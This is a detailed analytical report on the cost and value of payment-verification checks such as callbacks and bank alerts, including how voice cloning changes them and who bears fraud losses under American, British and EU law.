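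Fatigue lowers e, so extra checks can make a company less safe. Suppose the manufacturer extends callbacks from 1,000 requests to 5,000, and rushed staff now stop 40% of frauds instead of 80%. It spends another $40,000 a year, and its savings from the calls fall from $56,000 to $28,000.

### How voice cloning changes the calculation

Voice cloning can raise p by making attempts cheaper, and it lowers e for any check that relies on recognising a voice.

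Recognition costs almost nothing, so even a poor version of it beats no check at all. But a payer who already recognises the caller has to decide whether to add a callback, and the callback saves money only on impostors whom recognition missed:

Break-even rate for adding a callback = c ÷ [(1 − share caught by voice) × e × u × L]

The table uses the $50,000 example and counts the payer's $10. The share caught by voice comes from the listening experiments by Barrington and colleagues and by Tang and Groh.

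| Source of the recognition rates | Impostor is a human mimic | Impostor uses a clone |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 1 in 310 (89% caught) | 1 in 2,300 (17% caught) |
| Tang and Groh | 1 in 730 (74% caught) | 1 in 1,700 (41% caught) |

If 1 in 1,000 such requests is fraudulent, the callback was not worth its cost when impostors had to use their own voices, but it is once they use clones. Both experiments give this result, though if the supplier's $10 is included, only the rates from Barrington and colleagues still give it. The table probably understates how useful recognizing a voice used to be, because good mimics were rare. It also treats every listener as a stranger, although close colleagues may be harder to fool.

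Asking colleagues to listen too would restore little of the lost accuracy. In Tang and Groh's data, a majority of listeners rejected the clone in only 26% of the pairs, and listeners split evenly in another 16%. Some clones fool nearly everyone, and a criminal can generate several and choose the best.

A rise in p doesn't change the break-even rate, but it makes smaller requests worth checking. At one fraud in 1,000 requests, a $10 callback is worth making for requests above about $17,900. If cloning doubled the number of fraudulent requests, that threshold would fall to about $8,900. APWG counted 88% more wire-transfer BEC attacks in the second quarter of 2026, but that count doesn't show how many used a cloned voice.

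### How much to spend in total

The break-even rule can approve a whole programme of checks that includes some wasteful ones. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask instead how much a firm should spend altogether. In their model, an attack succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra, and with a lower probability S if it spends z dollars. If T is the chance of an attack multiplied by the loss from a successful one, the net benefit is:

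(v − S) × T − z

A firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar prevents less loss than the one before. For two broad families of functions linking spending to risk, they prove that the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect without that spending.

The manufacturer would expect to lose $70,000 a year without callbacks, so the 37% limit is about $26,000. Callbacks on changes cost $10,000, well below that limit. Having a manager spend two minutes reviewing every call would add about $2,900, which is worth spending only if it raises the share of frauds stopped by more than four percentage points.

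*Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that mathematicians have extended the 37% figure to many other functions, but that it can fail outside their assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found functions that meet the original conditions and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised that share to close to 100%.

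Callbacks are a plausible exception. If a company can't tell which of its 1,000 changes are riskier, each call prevents the same expected amount of fraud, so the company should call about all of them or none. If the calls cost $40,000 instead of $10,000, that would be 57% of the expected loss, but making them all would still save the company a net $16,000.

Gordon and Loeb also assume no fixed costs, which suits phone calls better than supplier portals. They assume the firm considers only average losses, which is reasonable for a large manufacturer but not for a builder that one $50,000 fraud would bankrupt. The builder should check even when fraud is somewhat rarer than the break-even rate, much as people buy insurance that costs more than its average payout.

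The model covers a single period, but attacks often come in bursts. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) assume that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In one of their simulations, an attack triggers an average of 0.6 direct follow-ups, which makes the long-run attack rate 2.5 times what it would be without follow-ups. They find that a firm does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by fixing it in advance. Their model concerns cyberattacks in general, but a company that has just caught a fake supplier has good reason to expect more attempts. If p rises fourfold for a month, a callback that was worth its cost only above $50,000 is worth it above $12,500 during that month.

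### When criminals adapt

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed, and of their assumptions this one fits payment fraud worst. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also makes decisions, and finds that the defender's best level of spending is then generally well above the Gordon-Loeb figure.

Criminals can evade a fixed limit by staying just below it. Butler and colleagues describe fraudsters who probe a system for gaps and then place orders just under the amount that would trigger an investigation. Their software therefore gives extra weight to recent cases near that amount when it updates. If the manufacturer makes callbacks only above $10,000, a criminal who learns this will ask for $9,900. The company's records may show that small requests are rarely fraudulent, but those records could predate the limit.

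When $9,900 is at stake, a $10 callback breaks even if about 1 in 550 changes is fraudulent. The company can test for such fraud by phoning to verify a random tenth of the changes below its limit. If there are 600 of these a year, the 60 calls cost $600. They would miss most of the frauds, but they could show that criminals have moved below the limit, and a criminal could no longer be sure of avoiding a call.

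Criminals can also move to another company or bank. *APP fraud confirmation of payee developments and trends*, by the British law firm TLT, reports that the payments regulator saw scams move towards firms that had not yet introduced payee-name checks. Lloyds Bank's analysis, reported by Finextra, found that customers were up to 100 times as likely to report a payment as fraudulent if it involved a firm without the check. Some of that gap may instead reflect riskier kinds of payment at those firms.

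When a check drives criminals to other targets, it is worth more to the company that uses it than to all companies together. Suppose a callback saves a company $28,000 per fraudulent request, but criminals then steal half that amount from other firms. The net saving would fall to $14,000, and with labour at $20 per callback, the break-even rate would rise from 1 fraudulent request in 1,400 to 1 in 700. The company that makes the call still saves the full $28,000, while companies that don't call face more attempts and so have a stronger reason to start.

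Some frauds avoid supplier payments. The security company Fortra (2026) found that gift cards made up 59.9% of the cash-out methods in the BEC attacks it studied in June 2026. A rule about changed bank details does not cover an employee who buys $500 of gift cards for a fake chief executive. Even at $500, a call to the real chief executive saves more than it costs, on average, if more than 1 in 28 such requests is fraudulent. The true share for emailed requests to buy gift cards is almost certainly far higher.

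## Estimating the total friction cost

A single callback costs a few pounds, but British companies and banks make millions of checks a year. The nearest official estimates each cover only part of the total. Frontier Economics estimated that Britain's policies on APP fraud cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. That sum includes claims handling, disputes, reporting and compliance as well as fraud prevention. It counts only the increase since the policies began and leaves out the time of customers and suppliers. Frontier Economics subtracted it from the £73 million fall in fraud to get a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, which would be smaller if it included the cost of delays to customers.

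HM Treasury's assessment of payment holds, which the RPC reviewed, gives no figure for the cost of delaying legitimate payments.

Three flows of payments give a rough total for the United Kingdom in 2025: changes to supplier bank details, large one-off wires, and consumer payments that a bank stops for checking. For each flow:

Annual cost = number of checks × labour per check + number of payments delayed × real cost of each delay

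Payment networks publish how many payments they carry, but there seems to be no published count of how many supplier accounts change in a year or how many large wires anyone checks. Both figures in the estimate are therefore assumptions.

### What an hour is worth

*Late Payments Research* (Behrens, Jain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that British businesses spend 133 million staff hours a year chasing late payments, at a cost of £2.26 billion. That is £17 an hour, based on average wages. *How we analyse the costs and benefits of our policies* (FCA, 2024) adds 17.9% to wages for pensions and other non-wage costs, which brings the cost of a clerk's time to about £20 an hour. A manager who reviews a callback costs about £48 an hour if the pay gap between managers and clerks is as large in Britain as in America.

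The official value of a customer's time is much lower. The FCA uses £6.60 an hour at 2022 prices, a figure it borrows from transport planning. A 2014–15 study for the Department for Transport asked people to make hypothetical choices between journeys, trading time against money. Batley and Dekker (2023), in *Valuing Consumers' Time in our Cost-Benefit Analysis*, explain what those choices measure:

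Value of travel time saved = value of leisure time − value of time spent travelling

Passengers can read on a train, so saving an hour of travel is worth less to them than gaining an hour of leisure. Batley and Dekker found no equivalent evidence for time spent dealing with financial firms, but judged the travel figure a reasonable approximation. A study of banking would cost money, and consumers' time is usually a small part of the FCA's calculations.

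A call from the bank's fraud team takes up people's time, and they mind losing time more than they value gaining it, so the FCA's method applies a multiplier of 1.15. A second multiplier of 1.103 applies because the loss is 15 minutes instead of the 10 in the transport figure, and a third of 0.9895 corrects for differences between travellers and financial customers. Together they raise £6.60 to £8.28. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026) confirms that planners increase the value by 1.5% a year in real terms. Applying that increase, and assuming that prices rose by about 15% between 2022 and 2025, gives about £10 an hour.

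The true value could be much higher. If an hour on the phone to a bank has no value in itself, the customer loses the full value of an hour's leisure, which is 4.65 times the travel figure, or about £37 in 2025. The FCA expects to use that multiplier rarely, but few people enjoy talking to a fraud team, so £37 an hour is a reasonable high estimate. The travel figure, about £8 an hour at 2025 prices, is the low estimate.

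### Consumer payments stopped by a bank

The bank flow is the easiest to estimate because there is an official range for the number of alerts, 2.7 million to 16.4 million a year. Treating them all as consumer payments is only a small simplification because, according to the RPC, non-personal customers accounted for only about 3.4% of the investment, romance and impersonation scams that holds are most likely to affect.

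If every alert leads to a 15-minute call and the customer's time is worth £15 an hour, each alert costs the customer £3.75, and the total is about £10 million to £62 million a year. Using the official value of £10 an hour lowers the range to £7 million to £41 million. At that lower value, the Treasury's best estimate of about 8 million alerts gives a total of £20 million.

Many alerts never reach a customer, because an analyst reviews the payment and releases it. If half of the 8 million alerts reach a customer, the cost to customers falls to £10 million. The cost of bank staff time is higher. If each completed call takes 13 minutes of staff time, as in the central estimate for a callback, 4 million calls cost £17 million. Five minutes of analyst time on each of the 8 million alerts would add £13 million.

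Some payments also arrive late. If 10% of alerts last beyond the next business day, as UK Finance assumes for illustration, 800,000 customers a year face a longer hold. The interest they lose is trivial, since the average single immediate payment through Faster Payments was £727 in 2025. The bigger cost is the time spent apologising to a builder or rearranging a delivery. If that takes each customer half an hour, it adds £4 million and brings the central total for this flow to £45 million.

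This estimate is probably a little high as a friction cost, because perhaps 5% to 25% of alerts concern real scams, where the time is well spent. But it also assumes that every delay wastes only half an hour, and a family whose house purchase falls through because of a delay would lose far more.

### Changes to supplier bank details

Bacs, the British system that carries wages, benefits and many supplier payments in batches, is the best starting point for business payments. *Bacs processing statistics 2025* (2026) lists 139.5 million general business-to-business credits and 7.4 million credits from local authorities to businesses, or about 147 million in all. It also lists 34.7 million settlements to retailers, which the estimate excludes because they presumably go to the same shops repeatedly. Companies also pay suppliers through Faster Payments, but its published figures don't separate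 business payments from the rest.

The central case assumes one new or changed account for every 50 payments, the same ratio as the manufacturer with 50,000 payments and 1,000 changes. That gives 2.9 million changes a year. As a rough cross-check, Behrens and colleagues' figures imply about 5.5 million businesses in the UK. If 2% of them changed banks in a year and each had 20 business customers to tell, that would make 2.2 million changes, not counting new suppliers. These inputs are also guesses, so the check shows only that 2.9 million isn't absurd.

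It is also unclear how many changes lead to a phone call. Nearly all the treasurers in AFP's American survey said their organizations make callbacks, but few of those organizations are as small as a British builder with one bookkeeper. The central case assumes that companies make a proper callback on half of all changes, or about 1.5 million times a year. Each callback takes 23 minutes of work between the two sides, which costs £8.60 at British wages, so the labour comes to £12.6 million a year.

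Delay adds almost nothing to the total cost. If one callback in 20 makes a £5,000 payment a day late, and the supplier pays 8% to borrow while the payer earns 4% on its cash, the net loss is 55p per late payment, or about £40,000 a year.

### Large one-off wires

CHAPS is Britain's system for settling high-value payments irrevocably on the same day. Banks and other financial institutions sent 12.9 million wholesale payments through it in 2025, according to Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026). The remaining 40.1 million payments, apart from a few returns, averaged £627,139 and include those from companies and individuals.

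Most of those 40.1 million payments are probably routine transfers to familiar accounts, which nobody needs to confirm by phone. The central case assumes that somebody checks 3% of them, or 1.2 million. If each check takes as much labour as a callback, the checks cost £10 million in total. The true figure could be several times larger or smaller, and the count leaves out some large payments sent through Faster Payments, which accepts transfers of up to £1 million.

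Delay matters more here because the amounts are large. With the same 4-point interest gap, one day's delay on an average CHAPS payment costs £69, eight times as much as the phone call. If 5% of the checked payments arrive a day late, the loss is about £4 million.

### The total

The table gives every assumption that changes between the three cases. The low and high labour costs use the low and high callback times.

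| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or changed supplier accounts, as a share of 147 million payments | 1% | 2% | 4% | Assumed |
| Share of those that get a callback | 25% | 50% | 75% | Assumed |
| Share of 40.1 million CHAPS payments checked | 1% | 3% | 10% | Assumed |
| Labour per business check, both sides | £2.30 | £8.60 | £24.70 | Assumed minutes, official wage data |
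| Business checks that make a payment late | 1% | 5% | 10% | Assumed |
| Length of that delay | 1 day | 1 day | 7 days | Assumed |
| Bank alerts | 2.7 million | 8 million | 16.4 million | Official range |
| Alerts that reach a customer | 25% | 50% | 100% | Assumed |
| Customer's time, per hour | £8 | £10 | £37 | Official, adjusted to 2025 |
| Bank staff time per customer reached | 5 min | 13 min | 35 min | Assumed |
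| Analyst's time per alert | 2 min | 5 min | 10 min | Assumed |
| Alerts held beyond the next business day | 5% | 10% | 38% | Industry figures |

| Annual friction cost, £ million | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to supplier bank details | 1 | 13 | 110 |
| Large one-off wires | 1 | 14 | 292 |
| Consumer payments stopped by a bank | 5 | 45 | 513 |
| **Total** | **7** | **72** | **915** |
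| Of which delay | 1 | 8 | 310 |

The central total is £72 million. The low and high totals are both unlikely, because each requires every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. A total between £30 million and £200 million is plausible, though this narrower range is based on judgement rather than calculation.

Bank staff account for about £31 million of the central total. This is somewhat below Frontier Economics' estimate of £44 million to £56 million, which covers more activities but counts only the increase since the policies began. Because the two estimates measure different things, their similar size is only weak support for the £31 million figure.

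### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time, and leaving the others at their central values, shows where better data would help.

| Assumption changed | Total at its low value | Total at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per completed call, for companies and banks | £44 million | £144 million |
| Number of bank alerts | £42 million | £119 million |
| Share of CHAPS payments checked | £62 million | £106 million |
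| Share of alerts that reach a customer | £58 million | £99 million |
| Value of customers' time | £69 million | £110 million |
| Length of delay to business payments | £72 million | £97 million |
| Number of supplier accounts that change | £65 million | £84 million |

The total depends most on the length of a phone call. This is also one of the easiest inputs to measure, since many banks already record call lengths and a company can time its own calls. Valuing customers' time at £8 or £10 an hour makes little difference to the total, even though this looks like the most debatable number in the model. The value matters only near the £37 upper limit.

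Banks also hold the data needed to determine the number of alerts and the length of holds. The FCA (2024) suggested, when consulting on its guidance, counting the payments that banks delayed and then completed, which would nearly be a direct count of false alarms.

### How much harm a delay could do

The estimate counts the delay to business payments only as a small loss of interest, totalling £4 million. This may be too low, because a supplier that isn't paid on time has to chase the money, and a weak one may not survive. The Department for Business and Trade's *Late Payments* (2025) puts the cost of poor payment behaviour between British businesses at £10.7 billion a year.

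The late-payment figure can provide an upper limit. Behrens and colleagues, who produced it, estimate that customers owe British businesses £26 billion in late payments at any given time. Dividing £10.7 billion by £26 billion gives an annual cost of 41p for each pound that is late. In the central case, checks hold about £104 million of business payments past their due date at any time, nearly all in CHAPS. At 41p in the pound, the annual cost of these delays would be £43 million instead of £4 million, and the total friction cost would rise from £72 million to about £111 million.

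That is almost certainly too high, because most of the £10.7 billion comes from harm that a short delay doesn't cause. Business closures make up £3.2 billion, lost investment £1.7 billion, legal costs £1.2 billion and debt collection £1.1 billion. A short delay might cause some of the other two costs, which are £2.3 billion for staff time spent chasing invoices and £1.2 billion for selling or borrowing against unpaid invoices. Counting only those two lowers the rate to 13p in the pound and the cost of delay to about £14 million.

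The research also covers a much worse problem than verification. It counts payment terms longer than 60 days as late payment, even when the supplier agreed to them. The Department for Business and Trade cites a survey by the credit management firm Intrum, which found that British businesses waited an average of 18 days beyond the agreed terms. A supplier can usually cover one day's shortfall from cash in the bank, but after 18 days it may have missed its own payroll, so the harm per day probably grows with the length of the wait.

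The harm also depends on the size of the business waiting for the money. Late payments tie up 4.6% of annual turnover at affected businesses with fewer than ten employees, but only 0.2% at affected businesses with more than 250. A delayed £627,139 transfer is more likely to be going to a large company, which can manage the delay, than to a small one. Applying one rate to every pound therefore exaggerates the harm from delayed wires, though it might understate the harm to a few small suppliers.

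The £10.7 billion estimate is uncertain, and the researchers give a range of £4.7 billion to £17.6 billion. For closures, the largest item, they compared 143 businesses that called late payment a big problem with 157 similar businesses that did not. By 2019, 20% of the first group and 7% of the second had closed, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. A similar analysis of investment found no significant effect, so that item relies on survey answers from businesses. The researchers also note that when one firm closes or invests less, a competitor may gain some of its business.

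They did leave out interest on money that businesses borrowed because of late payment, since it is a transfer from one business to another.

### What the three flows leave out

Setting up a check costs money before anybody makes a call. In the FCA's standard cost model, a "minor" software project at a large firm takes 546 person-days. If each of the 47 institutions connected directly to Faster Payments carried out one such project, with staff costing £48 an hour, their combined one-off cost would be about £9 million.

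Training could cost much more than the checks. The FCA allows £700 a day in its model for each person on an external course. Sending one employee from each of the roughly 275,000 British businesses with at least ten staff on a one-day course would cost about £190 million, more than twice the central total for a year of checks. Most companies would choose something cheaper, such as a half-hour briefing, and would cover other kinds of fraud too.

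The estimate also excludes payee-name checks, of which Britain makes about 730 million a year. If 15% came back as "no match", a rate between the early French and Luxembourg results, and each took the payer one minute, they would add £18 million. The estimate also leaves out sales that fall through and the worry of a customer whose savings seem to have disappeared for three days.

### The part that synthetic media caused

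Most of the £72 million cost would exist without synthetic media. Fresno's staff were already supposed to phone suppliers about changed payment details in early 2020, and UK Finance was measuring bank alerts in 2021, before cheap voice cloning was widely available. The cost of fake voices and faces includes only the additional checks they prompt and any extra minutes they add to each check.

For businesses, the clearest extra cost comes from callbacks that staff would once have skipped because they recognised the caller. If these now make up one in ten business checks, they add £2.7 million. The share is probably smaller for banks, because a typical alert concerns an odd payee or an unusually large payment, whether or not anyone faked a voice. If synthetic media accounts for 2% of alert costs, it adds another £0.9 million. The central estimate of the total extra cost is therefore about £4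 million a year.

| Share of checks that synthetic media caused | Business checks | Bank alerts | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | None | £0.5 million |
| Central | 10% | 2% | £4 million |
| High | 30% | 10% | £13 million |

These shares are the weakest numbers in this estimate, since no survey measures them. Similarly, Frontier Economics thought that AI would probably have increased APP fraud without the policies, but could not say by how much. A company could measure its own share by having staff note, on each callback record, whether they had already spoken to the person and recognised the voice.

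The extra cost is also likely to grow, because many companies have not yet changed their rules. If every British company stopped accepting a familiar voice and called back on all 2.9 million changes instead of half of them, checking them would cost another £13 million.

### Comparison with fraud losses

Criminals took £576 million through APP fraud in 2025 despite the checks, eight times the central friction cost. The checks are justified only if they save at least as much as they cost, but the amount they save is unknown. UK Finance (2026) reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised payment fraud, or 70p of every £1 criminals tried to steal, but it gives no equivalent figure for APP fraud.

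In the central case, the checks would pay for themselves if they stopped 11p of every £1 of attempted APP fraud, ignoring money that victims would have recovered anyway. That seems easy to achieve. In the high case, they would have to stop 61p, which is much less certain.

To cover their cost, the business checks must stop a larger share of attempted fraud than the bank alerts, because they protect against a smaller category of fraud. Callbacks on supplier changes and large wires cost £27 million in the central case, while losses to CEO fraud and invoice fraud totalled £47 million. The checks would therefore have to stop 37p of every £1 attempted. Callbacks should do better than that if they are done well, but might not if staff skip them on most fraudulent requests.

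The case for checking is weakest for routine large wires. Frontier Economics notes that fewer than 200 APP scams went through CHAPS in 2025, with losses of £17.6 million. That is about one per 200,000 non-wholesale payments, though existing checks presumably kept the number down. Confirming all 40.1 million of those payments by phone would cost about £345 million in labour, nearly 20 times the amount lost to the scams.

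## Who bears the loss when a check fails

How carefully a company or bank checks a payment depends partly on which of them loses the money if the check fails. When a steel buyer's clerk sends $80,000 to a thief, the buyer usually bears the loss. Its bank, the thief's bank and the real supplier can generally refuse to share it. The exceptions are growing, but most protect consumers rather than companies.

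### Authorised and unauthorised orders in American law

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every American state has enacted, governs wires and similar transfers between businesses. It treats orders the customer authorised differently from those it did not. Under the New York version, set out in New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), an order is authorised if the customer approved it or is bound by it under the law of agency, which makes employers answerable for what employees do within their authority. A clerk with permission to send payments therefore binds the company even if a cloned voice has deceived the clerk, and the bank owes nothing because it carried out a valid order.

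If a criminal logs in with a stolen password and sends the payment himself, the order is unauthorised, and the bank bears the loss by default. The bank can pass the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith. A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The customer can still avoid the loss by proving that the criminal did not get in through the customer's staff or systems, which is difficult.

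A customer that turns down a reasonable security procedure and agrees to be bound by a weaker one has a weak claim to recover its losses from the bank. Choice Escrow, a Missouri title company, declined its bank's offer of dual authorization, and criminals later sent $440,000 from its account to Cyprus. In 2014 a federal appeals court held the company responsible for the loss because it had declined the procedure. Dual authorization would have taken a second employee's time on each wire, but it might have stopped the theft.

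Banks have lost such cases too. Finextra's *ACH liability up for grabs as court finds against bank* reports two rulings from 2011. A Michigan judge held Comerica liable for wires that criminals sent after a phishing email fooled a customer's financial controller. The judge found that a bank dealing fairly with its customer would have stopped the wires sooner. In Maine, a magistrate found that Ocean Bank owed nothing for about $345,000 stolen in a similar attack, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012. Ocean Bank had asked its security questions on almost every payment, which gave the criminals' software more chances to capture the answers. Its staff also had not acted on the high risk scores the bank gave the stolen payments.

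The same test would apply to a bank that takes wire orders by phone and identifies customers by voiceprint. Because a judge considers what similar banks use, a voiceprint alone will become harder to defend as other banks add approval in an app.

Banks also try to decide by contract who bears the loss. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, consumers and small businesses accept responsibility for transfers in their name "whether or not authorized", if the bank acted in good faith and followed the agreement. The clause applies only as far as the law permits, and Article 4A limits how much a contract can change its rules on unauthorised orders. In November 2026, Citibank added terms on customers' responsibility when an AI agent acts for them.

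### Studco: the warnings nobody read

A deceived company may also try to recover the money from the bank that received it, especially if the name on the payment did not match the name on the account. The leading recent case, *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Niemeyer and Wynn, 2025), involved a fraud very like the steel buyer's.

Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for over nine years. In October 2018 it received an email saying Olympic had changed banks, and sent four payments totalling $558,869 to the new account without verifying the change. The email came from "Olysteel.net" instead of "Olysteel.com", and the account was at a local credit union in Virginia, although Olympic was based in Ohio. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, a longtime customer of the credit union who had answered a job advertisement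 and apparently believed she was handling money for a real estate business. Nobody recovered any of the money, and Studco paid Olympic again.

The credit union, 1st Advantage, had software that compared names and recorded a mismatch on the payments, but the software generated hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day and nobody read them. The trial judge held that reasonable routines would have exposed the fraud at the first payment and ordered the credit union to repay Studco.

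In March 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. Under Article 4A, a receiving bank may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. The bank has no duty to check, and what it could have learned through diligence does not count as knowledge. The Supreme Court declined in October to review the case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025). Texas law protects receiving banks even more explicitly, also letting a bank rely on the number whenever it processes the transfer in a fully automated way, according to the text in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 4A.207*.

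The Fourth Circuit's main practical argument was that reviewing harmless mismatches, such as a missing initial, would clog the payment system. Reviewing 1,000 warnings a day at one minute each would take about 17 hours of staff time daily and cost roughly $150,000 a year. To cover that cost, the credit union would have to prevent one loss the size of Studco's every three or four years. But it didn't need to review every warning, because a filter could have shown staff only large payments where the two names had no word in common. That much shorter list would have included the mismatch between "Olympic Steel Inc" and "Taylor".

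Under the rule, a bank also benefits from not noticing a mismatch. On 25 October 2018, the credit union's compliance manager opened an investigation after an alert about Taylor's attempts to wire money overseas. Two more Studco payments, worth over $150,000, arrived in November. Judge Wynn thought a court could infer that someone had seen the mismatch by then, so investigating weakened the credit union's defence. The ACH monitoring rules that took effect in 2026 could weaken other banks' defences in the same way, because a bank loses its protection for later payments once an employee investigating an alert notices a mismatch.

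Wynn still agreed that the credit union should win, reasoning that a payer can claim only from its own bank, in this case JPMorgan Chase, which can then claim from the next bank in the chain. The claim against the payer's own bank also often fails. Under New York State Senate's *Misdescription of Beneficiary* (2026), a company need not pay for a transfer that went to the wrong person because it was routed by account number, unless its bank proves the company had notice that this could happen. A signed record is enough proof, so the bank can protect itself with a sentence in the account agreement. The company is then left with a claim against the account holder, who has usually passed the money on.

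### When the supplier wants its money

Paying a thief doesn't normally settle a debt, so the supplier can demand payment again, as Olympic in effect did. A payer may object that the thief got in through the supplier's email account. In such cases, American courts have looked at who could have prevented the fraud, and have reached different results.

In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment*, a Florida case from 2015, criminals broke into both companies' email and tricked the buyer into sending them $570,000 meant for trucks. The judge left the loss with the buyer, which had received conflicting bank details and could have phoned the seller. In *Bile v. RREMC*, a 2016 Virginia case over a $63,000 legal settlement, the judge ruled for the payer. The payee's lawyer had known that someone was trying to divert the money and had not warned the other side, so the judge treated the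 settlement as paid.

*Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) allows a court to divide the loss between buyer and seller. A hacker used the seller's email account to persuade the buyer, another car dealer, to send more than $700,000 for 20 vehicles to the wrong account. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again, but a federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on how far each dealer had failed to take ordinary care.

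These cases make a record of the callback valuable to the steel buyer even when the callback fails, because the record is evidence of ordinary care. They also give a supplier a reason to warn its customers as soon as it finds an intruder in its mailbox. The two companies could avoid much of the argument over who bears the loss by agreeing in their contract that new bank details take effect only after a call between named people.

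### American cases in 2026

The main American disputes of 2026 concern individuals. New York's attorney general is suing Citibank under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which makes banks refund most unauthorised electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Courts have historically treated wire transfers as outside the Act, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026). The attorney general argues that a wire has three stages and the Act covers the first, when the bank takes money from the customer's account. Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers* explains that appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that the Act excludes wires, but the trial judge noted that none had considered this theory.

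The Second Circuit, the appeals court hearing the Citibank case, had not ruled by May 2026. A victory for New York would not help companies, because the Act covers only consumer accounts. A victory would also do little for consumers who were tricked into sending a wire themselves.

Lawsuits against payment companies and banks over scam losses have had mixed results. In July, a New York judge allowed the attorney general to proceed with a suit accusing the operator of the payment service Zelle of enabling more than $1 billion in scams (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that a federal judge dismissed a claim that Citibank had ignored warning signs while scammers took nearly $4 million from a man's family trusts.

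### Mandatory reimbursement in Britain

Britain goes much further for victims who sent the money themselves. Its mandatory reimbursement scheme covers payments from the accounts of consumers, micro-businesses and charities. According to UK Finance, the payment must also go from one UK account to another through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the victim must claim within 13 months, and the scheme reimburses up to £85,000.

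The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so unlike 1st Advantage, a receiving bank that ignores a suspicious account can lose money as a result. In the first year, firms reimbursed 88% of the losses within the scheme's scope.

The scheme excludes any business with ten or more employees and covers broadly the same customer groups as the voluntary code that preceded it. The usual justification is that a larger company can hire finance staff, negotiate with its bank and buy insurance. That is convincing for a multinational, but a builder with twelve employees is hardly better at spotting a false invoice than one with eight.

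UK Finance's figures count the money victims got back in 2025, whether from their bank or from the account they had paid. The figures include payments outside the mandatory scheme.

| Type of APP fraud | Personal accounts: lost | Personal accounts: returned | Business and other accounts: lost | Business and other accounts: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | £500.8 million | 64% | £75.6 million | 46% |
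| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £50.0 million | 80% | £5.5 million | 71% |
| Invoice and mandate fraud | £13.3 million | 71% | £28.0 million | 38% |
| CEO fraud | £0.7 million | Under 10% | £4.8 million | 23% |

Across both kinds of account, victims of CEO fraud got back 20% of their losses, about the same as in 2024. The likely reason is that most victims were companies too large for the scheme, or that the money went abroad. The £85,000 limit probably isn't the main reason, because the average case was about £28,000. The share returned on all business accounts rose from 36% to 46% in 2025, possibly because it was the first full year of cover for the smallest firms.

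The gap between the 20% and the 88% overstates the effect of the rules because the two figures measure different things. Some of the 20% came from money that banks froze in the thief's account, and the 88% excludes losses that the scheme doesn't cover.

### The European Union's new rules

EU law already requires banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, and a recent judgment makes those refunds harder to delay. The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) describes the case of a Polish bank customer who followed a fraudulent link and entered her login details on a fake copy of the bank's website. A thief used them to take about €700. The bank refused to refund her, alleging that she had been grossly negligent.

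The court ruled on 15 October 2026 that the bank must refund the customer first, by the end of the next business day, and can then try to recover the money by proving that the customer was grossly negligent. The bank may withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. Few banks will sue over a €700 loss, so who must pay first may matter as much as who is finally liable.

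The planned Payment Services Regulation extends refunds to some payments customers made themselves. If a fraudster poses as an employee of the customer's payment provider and tricks the customer into approving a payment, the provider will have to refund the full amount. The customer must report the fraud to the police and the provider, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The provider that receives a payment will have to freeze transactions it finds suspicious.

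EU governments adopted the rules in the Council on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A European Parliament committee approved them on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December. Banks would have 15 business days to refund victims, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, and the rules on payee-name checks and the related liability will apply after 27 months, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). If that happens in January 2027, the two sets of rules would apply from about October 2028 and April 2029.

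Some courts may already be ruling against banks. In May 2026, an Antwerp court decided the case of a couple aged 90 and 93 who had lost nearly €50,000 to a caller posing as a bank employee. *No more waffling*, by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, describes the decision as hard on banks.

The new refund right would not help the steel buyer, because it covers only fraud in which the criminal poses as the customer's payment provider. It excludes fraud that uses a cloned chief executive or a fake account manager at the supplier. The distinction has some logic, since a bank can teach customers how its staff behave and confirm a call in its own app, but has no comparable way to authenticate a customer's boss.

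### What American companies recover

AFP found that 30% of the American organizations that experienced payment fraud in 2025 recovered more than three-quarters of the lost money, while 20% recovered nothing. Large companies were more likely to lose money but tended to recover more of it.

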